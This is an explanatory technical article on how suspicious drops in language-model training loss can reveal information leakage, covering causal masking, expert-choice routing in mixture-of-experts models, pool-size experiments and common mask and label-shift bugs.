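# Suspicious drops in training loss as evidence of information leakage in language model pretraining

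## What training loss measures and what counts as leakage

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text, given the text so far. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text, score each prediction against the token that came next, and adjust the model's weights to lower the score. The training loss is the average score, and researchers watch it fall over the course of a run. Sometimes it falls much further than the change they are testing can explain. One possible cause is information leakage, in which the model's predictions draw on information that will be missing when someone uses the model to write text. The low loss then overstates how good the model is.

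### Loss, perplexity and their units

For a sequence of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct token:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain training loss. The model reads "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The training loss, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average over all tokens.

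The loss is in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that $-\log_2 p$ is the number of bits an ideal compression program needs to store the token if whoever unpacks the file has the same model, so a lower loss means a smaller file.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among ten tokens. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports a perplexity of 9.50 for a one-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The natural logarithm of 9.50 is 2.25, so the loss is 2.25 nats per token, and dividing by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ gives 3.25 bits per token. The paper's comparison model had a perplexity of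 9.56. The gap is 0.06 in perplexity but only 0.006 in nats, so the units matter when comparing a gap in a paper with one in a training log.

All these figures are per token, so they depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, counts this among the main obstacles to comparing perplexity across model families. Dividing the total bits by the number of bytes in the raw text removes most of the problem, but results still vary widely between texts. Greene measured the open model Qwen3-14B at 0.60 bits per byte on news articles from 2026 and 1.87 on *Finnegans Wake*. Before suspecting a leak, it is therefore worth checking that both curves come from the same text and tokenizer.

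### The causal constraint

When a language model generates text, it predicts one token, appends it, and predicts the next, so later tokens do not exist yet. During training, the whole sequence is available from the start. The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, can therefore process all positions in parallel and predict the next token at each one. The targets are the input shifted by one place. A single pass over 2,048 tokens yields 2,048 predictions to learn from, but the right answer for each position is also in the input, one place to the right.

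Training is only a fair rehearsal for writing if no position uses that answer. Write $f_t$ for the model's prediction at position $t$, which is its guess at token $t+1$. The causal constraint is

$$f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t,\,x_{t+1},\dots,x_T) = f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t,\,x'_{t+1},\dots,x'_T)$$

for every possible set of replacement tokens $x'$. In words: change anything after position $t$, and the prediction at $t$ must stay exactly the same. The other sequences in the same training batch must not affect it either, since they too will be absent later.

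Positions in a transformer exchange information through attention. Each position computes a score for every other position, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the values at those positions. The causal mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. If a programmer forgets the mask, the model can learn to copy token $t+1$ from the next position. This mistake is easy to notice because the loss falls towards zero while the model is nearly useless at writing. Leaks through other components that mix information across positions are more troublesome, because the causal mask only constrains attention.

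### Why researchers trust a lower training curve

When pretraining text appears only once, the training loss behaves like held-out loss, the loss on text kept out of training. At each step the software scores a fresh batch with the current weights before updating them on that batch, so the model has had no chance to learn from the batch when it is scored. In much of machine learning, by contrast, training loss is a poor guide to quality because a model can memorise its examples. Greene relates scoring before updating to prequential coding, a compression scheme in which sender and receiver train identical models in lockstep and encode each batch before learning from it.

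Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, explicitly treat the smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of test loss, provided the run uses fewer tokens than the corpus contains. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) includes a direct check, in which the two losses matched to roughly the sampling error of the held-out measurement (0.001 to 0.002).

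*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) uses held-out loss to compare runs that repeated their data, because the models with less unique text had better training loss only through overfitting. Repetition can also be the right choice. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), models with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter reached their lowest test loss on web text after four or six passes. In a run like that, the drop in training loss reflects both learning and memorisation.

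An undetected leak would distort any plan, forecast or comparison based on loss. Hoffmann and colleagues used the losses of over 400 models to work out how developers should divide a computing budget between model size and data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards.

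### Two kinds of leakage

Leakage was a problem in machine learning long before language models. A standard example is a program that predicts yearly salaries from a table with a monthly salary column. Another is a medical system whose training and test sets contain X-rays of the same patients, so it can score well by recognising their anatomy instead of disease. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) notes that the literature has no formal definition of leakage, and informally defines it as occurring when a model trains on information that should not be available during training and this alters the evaluation.

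Finding a leak does not show that it explains a result, because leakage sometimes has little effect. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which draws on 2,047 benchmark datasets, found effects close to zero when the leak passed only through averaged parameters. Choosing a model using test information inflated AUC, a classification score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by 0.013 to 0.045. Training on the evaluation data inflated it by 0.001 to 0.073.

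For language models, leakage can be defined as the use, in training or evaluation, of information that will not be available when the model is used. In future token leakage, which is analogous to the monthly salary column, the model's computation carries information from later tokens to earlier positions, violating the causal constraint. In data leakage, which is analogous to the repeated patient, the text being scored, or a near copy of it, has already reached the model through its training data, its context or a database it retrieves from. Low loss is then weak evidence of how well the model predicts unseen text, even if its computation is causal.

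Held-out text exposes data leakage if it really is fresh, because the model has seen no earlier copy of it, but it does not expose future token leakage. Evaluation normally runs the same computation over complete sequences, so the later tokens are in the input again and the model can still use them. Training loss and held-out loss then agree, and both are too low, so comparing them, the usual check for overfitting, gives false reassurance. The problem appears only when the model has to run one token at a time, as it will in use.

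### What makes a drop suspicious

A drop in training loss should raise suspicion when it doesn't match its supposed cause. A low loss alone doesn't prove leakage, since better models also have low losses.

Size is the obvious place to start. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted final loss with a formula in the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

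Here $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, and the other terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite training. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula and got $A = 482$ and $\alpha = 0.348$. With those values, doubling a one-billion-parameter model lowers the loss by about 0.08 nats. If a small code change lowered the loss of a model that size from 2.25 nats by a tenth, or 0.225 nats, getting the same gain from size alone would take roughly seventeen times as many parameters. The fit comes from one family of models on one corpus, so this is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, but it suggests that a bug is much more likely than a real improvement. A drop of a tenth is realistic, since Wang and colleagues attributed an abnormal drop of about that size to expert choice, a routing method that is the best-documented source of future token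 leakage.

Real improvements can also be large, so the size of a drop is a reason to check for leakage but not much more. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at OpenAI's base models on a fixed held-out set of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

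The nature of the change is usually more telling. Some settings should not improve prediction at all. For instance, how the software groups tokens for processing has no bearing on how predictable English is. If changing such a setting lowers the loss by a large amount, the change has probably let information leak, and the investigator can start by examining that setting.

The timing of a drop in loss can also help identify leakage, because ordinary learning is mostly gradual. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) followed a 1.7-billion-parameter model through training and found that its predictions from short contexts quickly came close to their final quality, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly. A sudden drop that coincides with a restart, a code change or the start of a second pass over the data needs an explanation.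 Sharp drops can have innocent causes, so timing is weak evidence unless the drop coincides exactly with one of these events.

The last sign would be decisive if anyone could apply it cleanly. Text has some inherent unpredictability, its entropy $H$, and no predictor restricted to the permitted context can achieve an expected loss below it:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) \ge H(p)$$

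Here $p$ is the true distribution of the next token, $q$ is the model's, and the middle term, which is never negative, measures how far $q$ is from $p$. Leaked information $Z$ lowers the minimum achievable loss by the amount that $Z$ reveals about the next token beyond what the context already gives. A leak of $k$ bits per token can lower this minimum by at most $k$ bits. Even a leak of a few bits can therefore have a large effect, because a model at 3.25 bits per token is, on average, only 3.25 bits short of certainty.

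Nobody knows $H$. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $E$, which should correspond to $H$, at 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu and colleagues got 1.82 from data they reconstructed from the original plots, and traced the disagreement to rounding and to an optimiser that had stopped too early. A loss of 1.75 would have looked unremarkable under the first estimate and impossible under the second. The floor also depends on context length. Scheibner and colleagues found that loss on web text keeps falling as context grows to about 10,000 characters, whereas loss on poetry seems to level off.

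A floor estimated for one text does not carry over to another. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a working estimate of 0.593 bits per byte with 512 bytes of context, compared with 0.638 for the best model measured, Kimi-K2-Base. Greene measured Qwen3-14B at 0.560 on a papal encyclical published a year after the model's release. That lower loss does not suggest a leak, because the text and settings were different. A loss below the floor is strong evidence of leakage only if the floor was estimated on the same text with the same context length, and the gap is well outside the estimate's error.

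### Mixture-of-experts layers and load balancing

The best-documented leak occurs in mixture-of-experts models, a design that many large models share. A standard transformer layer contains attention followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and activates only a few of them for each token. This lets the model have far more parameters without a matching increase in computation per token. Wang and colleagues' one-billion-parameter models have 64 such experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and use six per token, plus two that are always active.

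A small component, the router, makes the selection. It compares the token's internal representation $u_t$ with a learned vector $e_i$ for each expert and produces a score $s_{i,t} = G(u_t \cdot e_i)$, where $G$ is a fixed nonlinear function. In token choice, the usual arrangement, each token goes to the $K$ experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score:

$$h_t = u_t + \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } K} s_{i,t}\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(u_t)$$

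The selection for position $t$ depends on $u_t$ alone. If $u_t$ contains nothing from later tokens, neither does the output, so the layer respects the causal constraint.

Without a correction, though, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains that the rarely used experts then get too little training signal. The heavily used ones become bottlenecks, especially when the experts are on different processors. The common remedy is an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty proportional to $\sum_i f_i P_i$, where $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the expert's average score. The penalty pushes the router towards an even spread, but its gradients can conflict with those of the prediction task. Although it uses counts from the whole sequence, it doesn't breach the causal constraint, because it affects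 only the later weight update and is never used to compute the predictions.

Wang and colleagues drop the load-balancing penalty and give each expert a bias, which they add to its score when choosing the top $K$. After each batch, they lower the bias of overloaded experts and raise that of underloaded ones by a small fixed step. In their one-billion-parameter model, the busiest expert's load fell from 72% above an even share to 4% above, and perplexity improved from 9.56 to 9.50. They calculate the bias from earlier batches because load counts from the current sequence would include its later tokens, and a bias based on those counts would pass information about those tokens back to earlier positions.

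Expert choice routing balances the load perfectly by having each expert select a fixed number of tokens from a group, rather than having each token select its experts. Whether an expert selects a given token therefore depends on the other tokens in the group, including those that come after it.

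## Expert choice routing and the leak of future tokens

*Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* (Zhou, Lei and colleagues, 2022) proposed the method to balance the load across experts. The paper reports that some experts in token-choice models ran 20% to 40% over capacity, so the software dropped many of the tokens sent to them.

### How an expert picks its tokens

Each expert picks from a routing pool, a group of tokens that the software ranks together. In Zhou and colleagues' models the pool is the whole training batch. With $n$ tokens in the pool and $e$ experts, each expert takes

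$$k = \frac{n \times c}{e}$$

tokens, where the capacity factor $c$ is the average number of experts per token. The router scores every token for every expert, just as in token choice, but the software then ranks the tokens for each expert and keeps the top $k$. Each expert runs its network on the tokens it picked, and the layer adds the outputs, weighted by score, at the positions those tokens came from.

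A token may therefore get several experts or none, and a token with none passes through the layer unchanged. In one 64-expert model, 23% of tokens went to three or four experts and about 3% to more than four. Zhou and colleagues considered this variation an advantage, since difficult tokens can get more computation. Their models also reached the perplexity of a comparable token-choice model in less than half the training steps. But they warned that the selection uses both past and future tokens, so the method might not work directly for generating text.

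### A four-token example

Take the sentence "She drank tea today" and a layer with two experts and a capacity factor of 1, so that each expert takes two of the four tokens. Suppose one of the experts scores "coffee" much higher than "tea". Its picks then depend on the third word:

| Position | Score, if the third word is "tea" | Picked | Score, if the third word is "coffee" | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
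| 1: She | 0.7 | yes | 0.7 | yes |
| 2: drank | 0.5 | yes | 0.5 | no |
| 3: tea / coffee | 0.3 | no | 0.8 | yes |
| 4: today | 0.2 | no | 0.2 | no |

The score of "drank" is 0.5 in both cases, because the router computes it from that position's own representation, which contains no information from later words. But when "coffee" follows, it scores higher and takes the expert's second place, so the expert does not process "drank".

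The model predicts the third word from position 2, whose representation leaves the layer as $u_2 + 0.5\,\mathrm{FFN}(u_2)$ if that word is "tea" and as plain $u_2$ if it is "coffee". Later layers can learn to distinguish the two. If the two words were equally likely given "She drank", the best prediction without the leak would have an expected loss of 0.69 nats, and the leak could remove all of it. This code can arise without anyone designing it, because training favors any change in the weights that lowers the loss, including changes to the router's scores that make the picks more informative.

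When the model writes text, the sequence stops at "drank", so there is no third word to compete for the expert. If the expert still takes half of the tokens, it takes "She" and leaves out "drank", which the later layers treat as a sign of "coffee". If it takes two tokens, it takes both, which the later layers treat as a sign of "tea". Neither signal has anything to do with what should come next. Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity*, give this mismatch as their reason for keeping token choice, even though they wanted the variable computation that expert choice offers.

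### How much information the picks could carry

Each expert either selects the token at a given position or doesn't. A real model has many experts in many layers, and Wang and colleagues calculated the most information, in bits per token, that all these choices together could leak. This maximum is the leak capacity, and it is the same whether or not the model uses the leaked information.

Let a layer have $N$ experts, of which each token gets $K$ on average, and let $R = K/N$. In a pool of $T$ tokens each expert picks $RT$ of them, which it can do in $\binom{T}{RT}$ ways. The $N$ experts pick independently, so the number of possible patterns is that figure to the power $N$. Taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens gives the capacity per token:

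$$I = \frac{N}{T}\log_2\binom{T}{RT}$$

To simplify this, write $m$ for $RT$. The binomial coefficient is a product of $m$ fractions, $\frac{T}{m}\cdot\frac{T-1}{m-1}\cdots\frac{T-m+1}{1}$. None of them is smaller than $T/m$, so the product is larger than $\left(\frac{T-m}{m}\right)^m$. Since $\frac{T-m}{m} = \frac{1-R}{R}$ and $NR = K$,

$$I > \frac{N}{T}\cdot RT\,\log_2\frac{1-R}{R} = K\log_2\frac{1-R}{R}$$

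Wang and colleagues calculate the possible leak for a model with 16 experts, an average of two per token, and nine mixture-of-experts layers. Here $R = 1/8$ and $(1-R)/R = 7$, so each layer can carry more than $2\log_2 7 \approx 5.6$ bits per token, and nine layers can carry more than 50. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits, so nine layers have enough capacity to identify the next three tokens. Even one layer can carry more than 3.25 bits per token, which was the loss of their one-billion-parameter model.

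The calculation assumes that every pattern of picks is possible and gives the position entirely new information. In practice, a token's identity and its past largely determine which experts pick it, and the position already has that information. The router also computes its scores with a single linear step, so it can't produce every pattern. The 50-bit figure therefore shows that there is enough capacity for a serious leak, but it doesn't measure how much a trained model will leak.

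The pool size $T$ cancels out of the simplified formula. The exact count grows slightly with the pool, from about 77 bits per token at 512 tokens to 78 at 8,192. By this reasoning, a small pool should leak no more than a large one.

### The DeepSeek experiment

Wang and colleagues found otherwise when they trained a two-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 100 billion tokens, using expert choice with pools of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. Their training sequences were 2,048 tokens long, so the pools covered a quarter of a sequence, one sequence and four sequences. The loss fell abnormally, by about 10%, with the 512-token pool but not with the larger pools.

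Changing the pool size should not make text more predictable, and the drop was far too large to be a side effect of better load balancing. Wang and colleagues then shuffled the tokens across the batch before dividing them into pools of 512. Each expert still picked the same share of tokens from pools of the same size, but a token's neighbours were now mostly in other pools. The drop went away, though the paper is inconsistent about how completely. It describes the drop as mitigated in the main text but eliminated in the caption to the loss curves.

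That difference matters a little, because shuffling should remove almost all of the leak. Their one-billion-parameter model used batches of 1,152 sequences, or about 2.4 million tokens. If the larger model used the same batch size and the shuffle covered the whole batch, a token had about a 1 in 4,600 chance of sharing its pool with the next token in its sequence. A sizeable remaining drop would then need some other cause.

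Shuffling also makes the pools more diverse. A run of 512 consecutive tokens often comes from a single document, so an expert that specialises in computer code may have to take its full quota from a pool that is all poetry. After shuffling, each pool is a small sample of the whole batch. If this has any effect, it should lower the loss, because the experts get more suitable tokens, but Wang and colleagues saw the loss go back up. Diversity is therefore unlikely to explain their result, unless competition within a single document has some benefit.

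One could check this by building each 512-token pool from 256 pairs of neighbouring tokens, drawn from random places in the batch. These pools would be nearly as diverse as shuffled ones, but half of the tokens would have their successor in the pool. If the loss dropped again, diversity could not be the reason.

Wang and colleagues compared training curves, which show that the model exploited something about unshuffled small pools. They did not measure the same model's loss without access to later tokens, which would have shown directly how much of the 10% was false.

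### Why a small pool leaks more

An expert that takes one token in eight takes 64 from a pool of 512. If a later token's score rises above the cutoff, the lowest-scoring of those 64 loses its place. A change in the next word therefore affects the current position only if the current token has the lowest score of the 64. In a pool of 8,192, the expert takes 1,024 tokens, and this is one-sixteenth as likely. The toy example, with only two places, makes the leak look much easier than it is.

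Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, derive a better bound from this. Picking the top $k$ tokens is the same as picking every token that scores above some cutoff. Because the scores are causal, the rest of the pool can affect a token only through the cutoff. Computers store the cutoff in a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, so it can leak at most that many bits to the whole pool, however many tokens the pool has.

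Compression makes it clear what this means for the loss. Suppose someone stores all the cutoffs for a pool and then compresses the text with the leaky model. The stored cutoffs are enough to reproduce the routing one token at a time, so the text can be recovered. On average the total file cannot be smaller than the entropy of the text, and the leak can therefore save no more bits than the cutoffs take up. For the model with 16 experts and nine layers, 16-bit cutoffs take up $16 \times 9 \times 16 = 2{,}304$ bits per pool. Dividing by the number of tokens gives a limit on the leak that shrinks as the pool grows:

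| Pool size (tokens) | Limit from counting patterns (bits per token) | Limit with 16-bit cutoffs | Limit with 32-bit cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 77 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 2,048 | 78 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 8,192 | 78 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

A 10% drop from a loss of 2.25 nats is about 0.32 bits per token. The limit on leaked information easily allows a drop of that size with a pool of 512 tokens, but barely or not at all with 8,192. The middle row fits less well, because the limit also allows the drop with a pool of 2,048, where Wang and colleagues did not see one. However, the limit is only an upper bound, and training may not find a code that comes near it.

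Sun and colleagues also prove that a cutoff with unlimited precision could carry as much information as the number of possible patterns of picks allows. In their construction, each token's score is the midpoint of the range where the cutoff could still be, so whether the expert picks the token reveals one more binary digit of the cutoff. A single expert's picks from $T$ tokens have at most $2^T$ patterns and so carry at most $T$ bits. Their description of the leak as growing faster than the number of tokens therefore cannot be right for a single expert, but the mistake does not affect the result for ordinary finite-precision numbers.

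### An earlier suspicion at DeepMind

Two years before the DeepSeek experiment, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues suspected a similar leak in another kind of routing (*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, 2022). They trained models at DeepMind with balanced assignment, which adjusts the scores so that each expert gets an equal share of the tokens, then sends each token to one expert.

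The adjustment applies the Sinkhorn algorithm to a table of scores with one row per token and one column per expert. The algorithm rescales the rows so that every token has the same total, then the columns so that every expert has the same total, and repeats until both hold approximately. Each token then goes to the expert with its highest adjusted score, as in token choice. If many tokens score highest for the same expert, the algorithm scales down that expert's column, and some of those tokens go to other experts. The amount of scaling depends on every token in the table, including later ones, so the adjusted scores are no longer causal.

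Training with reassignment alone became unstable in the larger models. Clark and colleagues proposed that reassignment opened a "subtle side channel" from later tokens to earlier ones, which larger models exploited until the validation loss diverged. They added a random shuffle of the tokens across processors before each processor assigned its own share. The shuffle fills each table with irrelevant tokens, so the adjustment carries little information about what follows any one of them. The instability disappeared, though they noted that the theory still needed confirmation.

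This is weaker evidence than Wang and colleagues' experiment. The symptom was a rising validation loss, but a leak that also operates in evaluation should make that loss too low. A leak could therefore explain the rise only if it worked less well in validation than in training, perhaps because the batches differed. Pool diversity is also a stronger alternative explanation here. Without the shuffle, each processor balances tokens from a limited number of whole sequences, which could force enough bad assignments to destabilise training even without a leak. Shuffling should help under either explanation, so the improvement does not distinguish between them.

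If the suspicion was right, this kind of leak will not show up in the small trial runs that developers use to check a new design, because only large models exploit it.

### When small pools raise the loss

A newer experiment by Sun and colleagues seems at first to contradict Wang and colleagues. They trained models of 575 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Each layer had 16 experts, and each token used an average of one, plus one that was always active. They varied the pool from about 2,000 tokens (a single sequence) to about 512,000.

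For evaluation, they replaced the top-$k$ selection with a fixed cutoff for each expert, set to a running average from training, so no later token could affect the routing. The train-inference gap is the difference between the training loss and this evaluation loss, which is measured with the model running as it will in use. They also scored the models on CORE, a collection of language tasks on which random guessing scores about zero.

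| Pool size (tokens) | Training loss (nats) | Evaluation loss (nats) | Gap | CORE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2k | 2.874 | 2.910 | 0.036 | 17.91 |
| 8k | 2.844 | 2.845 | 0.001 | 18.83 |
| 64k | 2.836 | 2.841 | 0.005 | 18.75 |
| 512k | 2.840 | 2.843 | 0.003 | 19.94 |

The smallest pool had the highest training loss, although leakage alone would have given it the lowest. Sun and colleagues attribute this to noisy selection. The top tokens in a small pool are a poor sample of the tokens an expert would pick from the whole corpus, so a token may get an expert in one pool and not in another just because the other tokens are different. The random variation in the cutoff shrinks with the square root of the pool size, so it is about sixteen times smaller with 512k tokens than with 2k.

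The two experiments do not directly conflict, because they hardly overlap. Sun and colleagues tested no pool smaller than one sequence, and Wang and colleagues also saw no abnormal drop at one sequence, only at a quarter of a sequence. Both effects may always be present, with noise having the larger effect in pools of 2,000 tokens and leakage in pools of 512.

Noise explains the higher training loss well, but the gap less well. Sun and colleagues argue that the noise becomes extreme when the model handles one token at a time. That would be true if experts picked from a pool of one token, but the evaluation used averaged cutoffs, which are steadier than those in training. A more plausible explanation is that the model was unprepared for the switch from quotas to fixed cutoffs. In training, each expert took exactly its quota of tokens from every sequence. With a fixed cutoff, an expert can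 take many tokens from one sequence and hardly any from the next.

A leak would also produce a gap, because the model would lose information it had learned to use and its loss would rise. The gap of 0.036 nats is about 0.05 bits per token, while the limit for this model with 16-bit cutoffs is about 1.4 bits. So the published losses cannot rule out a small leak that causes part of the gap, with noise causing most of it.

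A test on the finished 2k model could separate the explanations without new training. The experimenter would keep the top-$k$ selection from training and measure the loss on the same next token twice, first with the real text after the current position, then with everything after that position replaced by a different but plausible continuation, perhaps one generated by another model. Both runs would score the prediction against the real next token. The pool has the same size and much the same subject in both runs, so the selection is about equally noisy. The average loss will be the same in both runs if noise explains everything, but lower with the real continuation if the routing leaks usable information.

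*The Mask Is Not the Model* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler audit that changes only the last token and looks for changes at earlier positions. This audit could not show whether the model has learned to exploit the leak, because expert choice can fail it by design either way.

Another experiment could reproduce the noise without the leak by training a model with cutoffs from earlier batches, shifted at random for each sequence by as much as they varied in the 2k run. If the losses came out near 2.874 and 2.910, noise and the change of rule would be enough to explain the result. Adding a 512-token pool to Sun and colleagues' set-up would then show whether the DeepSeek drop appears in other models.

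### Balancing without future tokens

In the original paper, Zhou and colleagues suggested collecting many sequences, putting each token of a sequence in a different group, and letting the experts pick within each group. A token then competes only with tokens from other sequences, so its routing doesn't depend on the tokens that follow it. But when the model is in use, it needs a large batch of other text to route properly, and the answer to one person's question can depend on what other people are asking. Sun and colleagues count this as a privacy and safety concern for services with many users.

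Other repairs take the information for balancing from the past. Wang and colleagues call their bias method loss-free balancing. With $c_i$ for the load of expert $i$ in the last batch and $\bar{c}$ for the average load, the update to the expert's bias $b_i$ is

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i)$$

The bias affects only which experts a token gets, and the weight on each expert's output still comes from the original score. Wang and colleagues chose a step size $u$ of 0.001 because 0.0001 corrected imbalances too slowly and 0.01 made the biases fluctuate late in training. The method also worked in a three-billion-parameter model, where it reduced perplexity from 7.97 to 7.92 and the busiest expert's excess load from 52% to 4%, compared with the usual load-balancing penalty.

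Loss-free balancing gives every token the same number of experts, so it loses the variable computation that made expert choice attractive. Sun and colleagues keep it with expert threshold routing. Each expert has a cutoff $c_i$ and takes every token whose score is above it. After routing a batch, the software finds the $k$-th highest score $q_i$ in that batch, which is where expert choice would have put the cutoff, and moves the running average slightly towards it:

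$$c_i \leftarrow 0.999\,c_i + 0.001\,q_i$$

The cutoff reflects roughly the last thousand batches. A token's routing depends on its own score and a cutoff that is already set, so the same rule works in training and at inference. However, an expert's load varies from batch to batch.

Early in training the scores change too quickly for a running average to follow, so Sun and colleagues use ordinary expert choice for the first 4,000 steps, about a fifth of the run for their smaller model. Selection is not causal during those steps, but with a pool of about 512,000 tokens and 16-bit cutoffs, the leak is at most about 0.005 bits per token. They also keep each expert's load within 50% of normal during training to avoid running out of memory. These limits depend on the current batch, but they rarely took effect after the first 4,000 steps.

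Expert threshold routing reached an evaluation loss of 2.844, about the same as expert choice with large pools. The token-choice models had losses between 2.892 and 2.898. In a larger, 2.4-billion-parameter model, the advantage over token choice was 0.067 nats. Leakage during evaluation cannot explain this advantage, because the evaluation routing used no later tokens. Letting the number of experts vary from token to token seems to help by itself.

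### Models that select which tokens to process

The same problem occurs in models that don't choose among experts but save computation by letting some tokens skip part of the network. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) puts a router in front of an entire transformer layer. The router scores all the tokens in a sequence, the top $k$ go through the layer, and the others bypass it. In the best version, every other layer processed only 256 of the 2,048 tokens. This is expert choice with a single expert, so whether a token goes through the layer still depends on the tokens after it.

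Raposo and colleagues kept the top-$k$ selection during training and tried two ways to imitate it after training. One adds a penalty that pushes the router's output above 0.5 for tokens in the top $k$ and below 0.5 for the rest. The model can then use 0.5 as a fixed cutoff, but the penalty raises the language modelling loss by 0.2% to 0.3%. The other trains a small separate network to predict, from the current position alone, whether the token will be in the top $k$, which doesn't affect the main model's training.

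The small network was right at least 97% of the time soon after training began, compared with 87.5% for always guessing "not selected". This accuracy limits the leak, because a yes-or-no outcome that the past predicts with 97% accuracy can add at most 0.19 bits to what the past already gives, compared with 0.54 bits for an unpredictable selection of one token in eight. The leaks from several such blocks could still add up. In a more direct check, Raposo and colleagues switched from top-$k$ selection to the predictor on 500 million tokens of held-out text and saw little loss in performance. Their pool was one full sequence, and Wang and colleagues also saw no abnormal drop in training loss at that size.

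*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a model that runs tokens through the same block of layers up to three times. All tokens get the first pass, and the router selects two thirds for the second and one third for the third. Bae and colleagues identify the top-$k$ selection as a source of leakage and compare the same two repairs in a 360-million-parameter model. With otherwise identical routers, the penalty gave a loss of 2.882 and an average accuracy of 40.0% on tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt, while the separate predictor gave 2.889 and 39.4%. A simpler router with the penalty did best, at 2.867 and 40.1%.

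Another of their results is worth checking for a leak. Changing the function that scales the router's scores lowered the predictor version's loss from 2.889 to 2.872, but its task accuracy also fell, from 39.4% to 36.2%. Leakage could cause this if the router still had access to later tokens when the loss was measured but not during the tasks. A router that works poorly on short prompts could also cause it, and Bae and colleagues do not attribute the result to a leak.

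In the version they adopted, the penalty pushed the scores of selected tokens close to 1 and those of the others close to 0. Because the gap is so wide, almost any fixed cutoff between the two groups selects the same tokens as the top-$k$ ranking, and the model can apply the cutoff before the next token is generated.

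## Other parts of a model that can reveal the next token

Besides expert-choice routing, any operation that combines positions can leak information about later tokens to earlier positions, and so can a bug that misaligns inputs and targets. These leaks range from a fraction of a bit to the whole next token.

### Mask and label-shift errors

A missing causal mask leaks the most information. A single attention head (one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a layer) is enough to copy the next token. The head only has to learn to put all its weight on the next position and pass on a vector from there. That vector contains many numbers and can hold far more than the 15 to 17 bits that identify a token in a typical vocabulary.

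Lynx Cortex, a programming course, has students create this bug by changing one argument. The code still builds the mask, so anyone checking for one would find it, but it passes "None" to the attention function instead. The program doesn't crash, and the training loss drops to near zero almost immediately.

Tampering with a mask can also have less obvious effects. In the forum question *Is there a data leakage in causal masking?*, a user replaced the mask in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with one that was all "true" or all "false". The model learned to write natural language in both cases. The all-false mask may not have blocked every input, as the user had expected it to. If the software blocks a position by giving it a very large negative score, giving every position that same score makes the weights equal, so each position receives an average of the whole sequence, including the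 later tokens. A model trained with either mask should write badly, so the program may have been running a different copy of the code. The post does not include the loss, which would have helped to check this because it should have been close to zero with the all-true mask.

The loss can also go to zero when the mask is correct but the targets are misaligned with the inputs. *How to properly apply causal mask for next char prediction in MLP*, another forum thread, includes code that correctly scores the model's output at position $t$ against $x_{t+1}$. The post suggests that this shift makes a causal mask unnecessary, which is true for a network that processes each position separately but not for one with attention.

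If the programmer forgets to shift the targets, the target at position $t$ is $x_t$, which is also the input there. The model learns to copy its input, so during generation it keeps repeating the last token. A reply in *Built my own ChatGPT-like bot* suggests checking for a missing mask and a wrong offset when a home-made chatbot echoes its input. A missing shift does not violate the causal constraint, because the prediction at $t$ still depends only on tokens up to $t$. A test that changes later tokens and checks whether the prediction at $t$ changes would therefore miss the error.

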